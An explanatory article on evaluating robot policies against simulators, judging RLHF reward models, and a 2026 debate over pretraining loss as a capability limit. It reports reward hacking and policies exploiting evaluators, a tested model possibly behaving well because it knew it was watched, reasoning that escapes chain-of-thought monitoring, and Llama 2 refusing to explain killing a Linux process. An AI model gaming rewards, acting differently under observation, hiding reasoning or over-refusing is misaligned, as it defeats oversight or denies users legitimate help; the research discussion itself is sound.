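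The model can also be trained for this use. In *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) fit the model by minimising the variance of the final estimate instead of the model's prediction error. Luo and colleagues later did much the same for robots.

### What voids the guarantee

Choosing the paired trials by convenience is an easily avoided mistake. Suppose a simulator is accurate in easy situations but overestimates the success rate by 40 points in hard ones, and both are equally common. The right correction is −20 points. If the team runs only easy situations on the robot, it will measure a correction of zero and report a success rate 20 points too high. The team can test more of the hard situations, but it must then weight each result to account for the probability of selecting that situation.

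The estimate applies only to the population the team sampled, so random selection doesn't help if the test situations differ from those in deployment. In SureSim's main test of π0, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the additional library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, compared with a real average of 0.825. The difference may be due to chance, but if the library objects were harder, the estimate is too low for the objects the robot handled. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume both sets came from the same distribution.

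The correction also applies only to the policy that the team tested. If the policy learns to exploit the evaluator during further training, simulated success might rise from 80 to 95 per cent while real success stays at 60. The old correction of −20 points would give 75 per cent. The team therefore needs new paired trials for each version. Even then, the highest corrected score among several versions will tend to be too high. Ariq and Ahmad guard against this with intervals that hold for all comparisons at once, which is one reason their intervals are so wide.

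Rare failures are the hardest problem, because a small random sample will usually miss them. If a robot injures someone in one run in 200 and the simulator never produces an injury, 20 paired trials will contain no injury 90 per cent of the time. The corrected estimate of the injury rate and its usual standard error will then both be zero. A valid interval would still include injury rates of up to about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, the team would need about 300 real trials without an injury, however many simulations it runs.

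## Judging reward models by the language models they train

Chatbot developers, like robot laboratories, can run too few real trials. The real test of an answer is whether people find it good, but a training run produces far more answers than people can read. Developers therefore train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score meant to predict how much people would like the answer. They usually check that the reward model accurately predicts people's choices between answers, then use it to train a language model. However, the more accurate of two reward models sometimes produces the worse language model.

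### From pairs of answers to a score

The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which people preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard loss for one pair:

Loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Here r is the score of each answer. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13. The formula assumes that the probability that people prefer one answer to the other depends only on the difference in scores. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent probability that they prefer the higher-scoring answer.

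Developers then measure pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50 per cent.

A reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, and training makes its high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

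E[r] − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### The same mismatch with a third objective

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue that RLHF has the same objective mismatch as model-based reinforcement learning. The reward model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, and its loss does not depend on which answers the language model will write during training. The language model then learns to raise the score, even where the score is wrong.

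RLHF adds a third objective, the finished model's performance in evaluation. A cart-pole controller earns a return that can be measured directly, but a chatbot has no such return, so developers judge it with benchmarks and human ratings. These may disagree with both the reward model's accuracy and the score it gives during training. Lambert and Calandra say developers nevertheless commonly assume that the language model is improving as long as that score is rising.

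"The Alignment Ceiling" suggests that objective mismatch may contribute to some familiar faults of chatbots, such as long-windedness and needless hedging. Llama 2's chat model, for example, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The examples are consistent with this explanation, but this position paper doesn't measure how much of the behaviour came from the reward model.

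### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model very slowly. Suppose a language model gives three answers to a prompt with equal probability, and two reward models score them:

| | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
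| Second answer | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Third answer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.00007 | 0.67 |
| Initial gain in true reward | | 0.0022 | 0.11 |

If training can adjust each answer's probability separately, the initial gain in true reward, per unit of step size, is

Σ p² (r − r̄)(g − ḡ)

Here p is an answer's probability, r is its score, g is its true reward, and r̄ and ḡ are the averages of r and g over the language model's answers. For model A, the sum is (0.01 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0.01 × 1)/9 ≈ 0.0022. For model B, it is (1 × 1 − 1 × 0 + 0 × −1)/9 ≈ 0.11. Model B therefore improves the language model 50 times faster, even though it makes a mistake.

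In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so model A is better. Choosing between two answers with model A gives an average true reward of 0.44, compared with 0.22 with model B. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Training is provably slow when reward variance is low. Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores across the language model's own answers to a prompt. The minimum time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. Because the variance depends on which answers the language model tends to give, a reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for training another.

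### What rescaling changes

Much of model A's disadvantage comes from the scale of its scores. Multiplying them by 100 gives 2, 1 and 0, and model A then improves the language model twice as fast as model B. With the same λ, this rescaling also makes the penalty in the RLHF objective a hundredth as large relative to the reward. A fair comparison therefore has to put reward models on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments.

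A common scale doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose model A gives −1 to gibberish and 1 to brilliant answers, neither of which the language model ever writes. Its scores cover the full range, but those of the three likely answers are still only 0.01 apart. Normalising the scores separately for each prompt would spread them out, but it would also magnify differences that are just noise.

### Six reward models and one language model

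Razin and colleagues needed a known true reward to test the theory, so they used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts whose example answers came from the language model they were about to train. They made a sixth by narrowing the range of ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then used each of the six to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

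| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with its own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance across the six models. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the language model's own answers and −0.51 when it was measured on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM itself.

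The negative correlation for accuracy on the language model's own answers is largely due to the squeezed reward model, which nobody would build in practice. The other five rank in the same order by this accuracy as by variance, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two for ordinary reward models. But it does show that accuracy measured on other models' answers can be misleading. The reward model that was most accurate of the five on those answers was the least accurate on answers from the language model it was used to train.

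A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several language models. The best reward model depended on the language model. One reward model's scores had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised the scores it gave the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much.

### Reward errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair of answers equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these errors hardly affect training and others speed it up. An error is usually harmless if the bad answer's score is still below the language model's average, because training then makes the answer less likely. Errors in scoring answers that the language model almost never gives are also usually harmless, because those scores have almost no influence on training.

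An error can help when a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one. In one of their simulations, a policy gives the best answer (true reward 1) 5 per cent of the time and a mediocre one (0.8) half the time. Three bad answers (−1) make up the rest. Training pushes each answer up or down by its probability times the difference between its score and the average score:

| | Average score | Push on the best answer | Push on the mediocre answer |
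|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Mediocre answer wrongly scored −1 | −0.9 | 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 | 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05 |

With correct scores, training reinforces the mediocre answer eight times as strongly as the best one and so displaces the best one. The simulated policy kept giving the mediocre answer for a long time with those scores, whereas with the wrong score it moved straight to the best answer. But the error is risky, because if the policy had never happened to give the best answer, it would only have learned to avoid a fairly good one.

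The same effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier, giving half the reward for meeting either one could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both, but in the example that Shang and colleagues highlight, it learned both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

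### Accuracy on the training prompts and on a benchmark

These results suggest a better way to count errors, which Shang and colleagues define as "harm-aware" accuracy. It does not count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the worse answer scores below the language model's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward, and checked which measure best predicted the gain. They also measured accuracy on the prompts of RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark, using ArmoRM's scores to determine which answers were better.

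Their published figures for one of the four, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, give these results:

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gain | Gain lost by choosing the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training prompts | 0.14 | 26% |
| Harm-aware accuracy on the training prompts | 0.29 | 0% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts | −0.24 | 28% |

The last column compares the gain from the reward model that scores highest on each measure with the gain from the best of the 13. With so few reward models, any one of these correlations could be due to chance. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts correlated negatively with the gain for the other language models too, and Shang and colleagues conclude that it predicts training results far worse than accuracy on the training prompts. Even harm-aware accuracy never reached a correlation of 0.4 with the gain.

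The reward model internlm2-1.8B shows that accuracy can be badly misleading. It ordered 83 per cent of the training pairs correctly, and training with it raised the true reward of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.22. But training the 1-billion-parameter version with it on the same prompts lowered the true reward by 1.95, while eleven other reward models raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict the failure either, since it ranked internlm2-1.8B in the middle of the reward models.

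ArmoRM may favour reward models that share its biases. Shang and colleagues therefore repeated parts of the study with another reward model as the ground truth and with a GPT model judging the answers, and found similar trends.

### RewardBench 2 and the model's family

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

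The benchmark predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They used a fairly weak language model because a strong one gets most of its 16 answers right, so the choice among them matters less. The correlation may be lower for stronger models.

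They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which started with an average test score of 54.1:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, matching prompts | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, matching prompts | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
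| Built on Tulu, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns can't be compared because they use different sets of tests. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best of the 17 at choosing among answers, but training the language model with it brought almost no improvement. This reward model came from a different family than the language model, although both families descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Reward models trained on different prompts than those used in RLHF also did worse.

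Nine reward models matched the language model in both family and prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but training with any of them brought the language model's score to between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark did identify the three reward models that Malik and colleagues had spoiled by reversing their training preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.7, mainly because the three built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but low training results. The correlation would be different with a different mix of reward models.

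It is unclear why family matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the language model they were built on, but they did not test whether this explains the result. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, the best reward model for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was built on Llama, but the second best was built on Gemma, a Google model. A shared family seems helpful but not essential. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

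### Preferences that differ between users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two good answers better suits a particular user. In each of its 2,830 pairs, one answer covers the points the user cares about, and the other avoids them but is otherwise of high quality. The best model tested chose correctly in at most 75.9 per cent of pairs in any subject area. When the researchers gave it the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent, so the pairs are clear enough to judge when the criteria are known.

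The evidence that the benchmark predicts downstream performance is thin, although Ma and colleagues call it a robust guide. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and downstream performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. Two older benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper's confidence intervals cover uncertainty about each model's accuracy but not about the choice of models.

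The least accurate of the six reward models, internlm2-1.8B, came second in both uses, although it had badly damaged the small Llama model in the other study. The two studies used different language models and judged answers differently, which may be enough to explain the contrast.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model that helps at first can do harm if training continues too long. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller ones on its preferences, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the large model's score:

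Best-of-N: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-16 improves the true score by about 0.99. The improvement peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.02 with a million. This decline comes from the same selection effect that makes planners overrate their best plans.

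Work from 2025 and 2026 adds that the best reward model early in training may not be the best later. Razin and colleagues found that a language model trained with an imperfect, high-variance reward model could lead at first, but that its true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. More accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less change to the language model. A short trial may therefore select a reward model that would do worse than others in a longer run.

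Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that training is riskier than best-of-N. They trained the language model without any penalty for moving away from the starting model. Across six reward models and three subject areas, best-of-16 beat the starting model in all 18 cases, while the trained model did worse than the starting model in 7. With the best reward model, however, training raised the average score from 0.14 to 0.33, while best-of-16 raised it only to 0.23. The paper doesn't report how the reward models' own scores changed, so some of the seven failures may have come from unstable training rather than over-optimisation.

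Lambert and Calandra list partial remedies, including combining several reward models and limiting how far the optimiser can go. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In Malik and colleagues' tests, Tulu scored 60.3 when trained with DPO and 60.7 when trained with the best of the 17 reward models. DPO thus avoids one source of mismatch with little loss in score, but the preference pairs may still fail to represent what users want.

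### Which test to run

For best-of-N, a developer can use RewardBench 2 to shortlist reward models, giving most weight to the subject areas closest to the intended use. The developer should then have the actual language model write N answers to each of a few hundred typical prompts, have each shortlisted reward model choose among them, and have people or a reliable automatic check grade the choices. This test is inexpensive because the same saved answers can be reused for every reward model. It should use the N planned for deployment, because the selection effect grows with N.

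For training, a benchmark score is useful mainly for rejecting very poor reward models. A more informative test has four steps:

1. Start with reward models built on the same family as the language model, and train them on prompts like those planned for RLHF.
2. Have the language model answer a sample of the training prompts several times, and have people compare pairs of its answers.
3. Put the reward models on a common scale, and measure their accuracy on these pairs and the variance of their scores for each prompt. Reject any that do badly on either.
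4. Train the language model briefly with each of the remaining reward models, and compare the results using a measure that played no part in the training.

The short runs are the most compute-intensive step, but no measurement that takes less compute has yet predicted their outcome reliably. During the full run, the developer should keep grading saved copies of the language model with the independent measure, as engineers should for a policy trained in a world model.

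A developer who wants to compare finished language models needs a reward model that none of them was trained against. The developer should also check the reward model's ranking against human judgements of those models' own answers.

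## Using language-model loss as a measure of capability

Before developers train a chatbot with a reward model, they pretrain its language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and they track its progress by the prediction loss. In November 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed also using this loss to set limits on how capable AI models may become. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. The two companies' figures suggest that loss tracks capability fairly well while nobody targets it, though it would probably do so less well once a limit gave developers a reason to change it.

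### Loss, perplexity and tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The pretraining loss is the negative log-likelihood of the token that comes next, averaged over a test text, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). It is measured in nats.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 nats per token is a perplexity of 7.4, so the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 is a perplexity of 6.7. OpenAI reports the loss itself and calls it "log-perplexity".

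Per-token losses are comparable only if they come from the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Suppose one model splits a 100-character passage into 25 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, or 50 nats in total. Another model predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 20 tokens, so its loss is 50/20 = 2.5 nats per token. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens removes the difference, since both losses are then 0.5 nats per character.

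Losses on different texts can't be converted in this way. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase, which other laboratories do not have, so GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 can't be compared with the 0.237 that Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's case for a shared yardstick

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is equivalent to training a compressor, because a compression program can give short codes to likely tokens. The shortest possible code averages the loss divided by ln 2 bits per token. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could compress OpenAI's codebase to 1.43 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra could compress it to 1.10.

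According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the debate, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues for using loss because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and does not reach a ceiling as easily as benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and laboratories can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

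*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that each laboratory would adopt. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called on laboratories to agree on limits of this kind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

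OpenAI links some loss values to abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A low loss may therefore indicate that new abilities are coming but not which ones, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit.

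### A sevenfold acceleration

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the models released since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model, which they left out of the fit, has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from there to 0.70 in less than three months.

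Whether that rate will last depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the rapid fall a one-off. This can't be the full explanation, because Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. Counting unreleased models, it fell by 0.029 in the fourteen months to April 2026 and by 0.025 in the next seven months.

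The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. If they don't, longer tokens would have raised the newer models' loss and hidden some of their progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One criticism is that recent models train on more code, so the drop in their loss on code would overstate their gain in general ability.

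机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in capability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A given fall in loss therefore does not always bring the same gain in capability.

### Loss and capability at Anthropic

Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own losses in reply. 机器之心 gives them along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

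| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

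The correlation between the two columns is −0.98. Some of that is due to time, since newer models tend to have both a lower loss and better training after pretraining. But the correlation is still −0.95 among the seven models from 2026, and ranking those seven by loss alone would put only one neighbouring pair out of order. This is good evidence for Pachocki's side.

The first three rows are evidence for Kaplan's claim. The Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last of them scores 10.5 points higher than the first.

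### Equal loss, unequal models

OpenAI's older models show the same thing more strongly:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. o3 scores higher mainly because of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code after its developers have measured the pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to this stage. Because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining.

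Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much capability the loss misses. The study covers 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, with releases from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version on text newer than any model's training data, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula with two inputs:

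Predicted ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

Loss and date together account for 90 per cent of the variation in ECI under the formula. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52 per cent of the rate for the best public models, which improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The result hardly changed when Ivanov used web pages instead of code, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of test text distorts its curve.

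Ivanov infers from this that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. With such a cap, the best public models would gain about 14 points over two years instead of 27. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers unable to lower the loss further would put more effort into later training. Ivanov is also unsure whether results from public models apply to the leading laboratories' private models.

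Models can perform differently even after the same later training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used simplified datasets on which models of several sizes could reach the lowest possible loss. The larger models did better on later tasks, and so did models whose training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can hurt performance after later training. When they gave two versions of a billion-parameter model the same instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute the drop to parameters becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining goes on.

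Differences in training data also make losses harder to compare. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten benchmarks because loss on one fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset resembled it. Better data had made pretraining 12 times as compute-efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If the same holds at large scale, most progress comes from changes in data, which are the changes that make losses hardest to compare. However, Ivanov's models also learned from different data and their losses were still informative, so the problem seems manageable when models differ greatly in quality.

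### Once a limit depends on the loss

None of this evidence comes from developers who wanted their loss to look high. Under a limit based on loss, developers would want that, and Kaplan argues that they could do it with almost no downside. If a developer makes a model reserve 3 per cent of its probability for a token that never appears in the test text, every other probability shrinks by 3 per cent and the loss rises by −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03. The order of the other tokens stays the same, so the model is just as useful. An increase of 0.03 would be enough to make OpenAI's unreleased model look only as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

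An auditor would soon find a trick this crude, but Kaplan's examples are harder to police because they are ordinary engineering choices. A developer can change how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Any of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the final model. The developer doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, since a limit removes the reason to avoid such choices. Customers don't pay for a low loss, whereas a developer who wants a low benchmark score has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

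Kaplan also expects a cap to push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and considers that the more dangerous route. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in the reward of any one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task, as happens to policies that exploit a world model. In Anthropic's automated audits, four recent models misbehaved less as their pretrained versions grew larger:

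| Model | Misbehaviour score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The four models differ in size, not in how much reinforcement learning they had, so the audits can't show what a shift towards reinforcement learning would do.

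There is a good argument for limiting how low a model's loss can go, even if loss does not measure total capability. Developers monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out any reasoning. A limit might therefore hold back the abilities that are hardest to monitor, even if o3-like models kept improving by reasoning at length in writing. Kaplan accepts that unwritten reasoning is a real risk, but answers that pretraining would also improve the models used as monitors. Neither company has published figures that show which effect is larger.

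Loss is still a better measure of capability than the amount of training computation, which current law uses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify the most advanced models by whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that were the most capable of their time, because better algorithms have raised capability more than extra computation has.

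Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add benchmark scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories would test unreleased models. With both a loss and a capability score, they could look for models far more capable than expected from their loss. Heavy reinforcement learning and a manipulated loss would both produce this gap, so the evaluators would also need the training records to tell which had happened.
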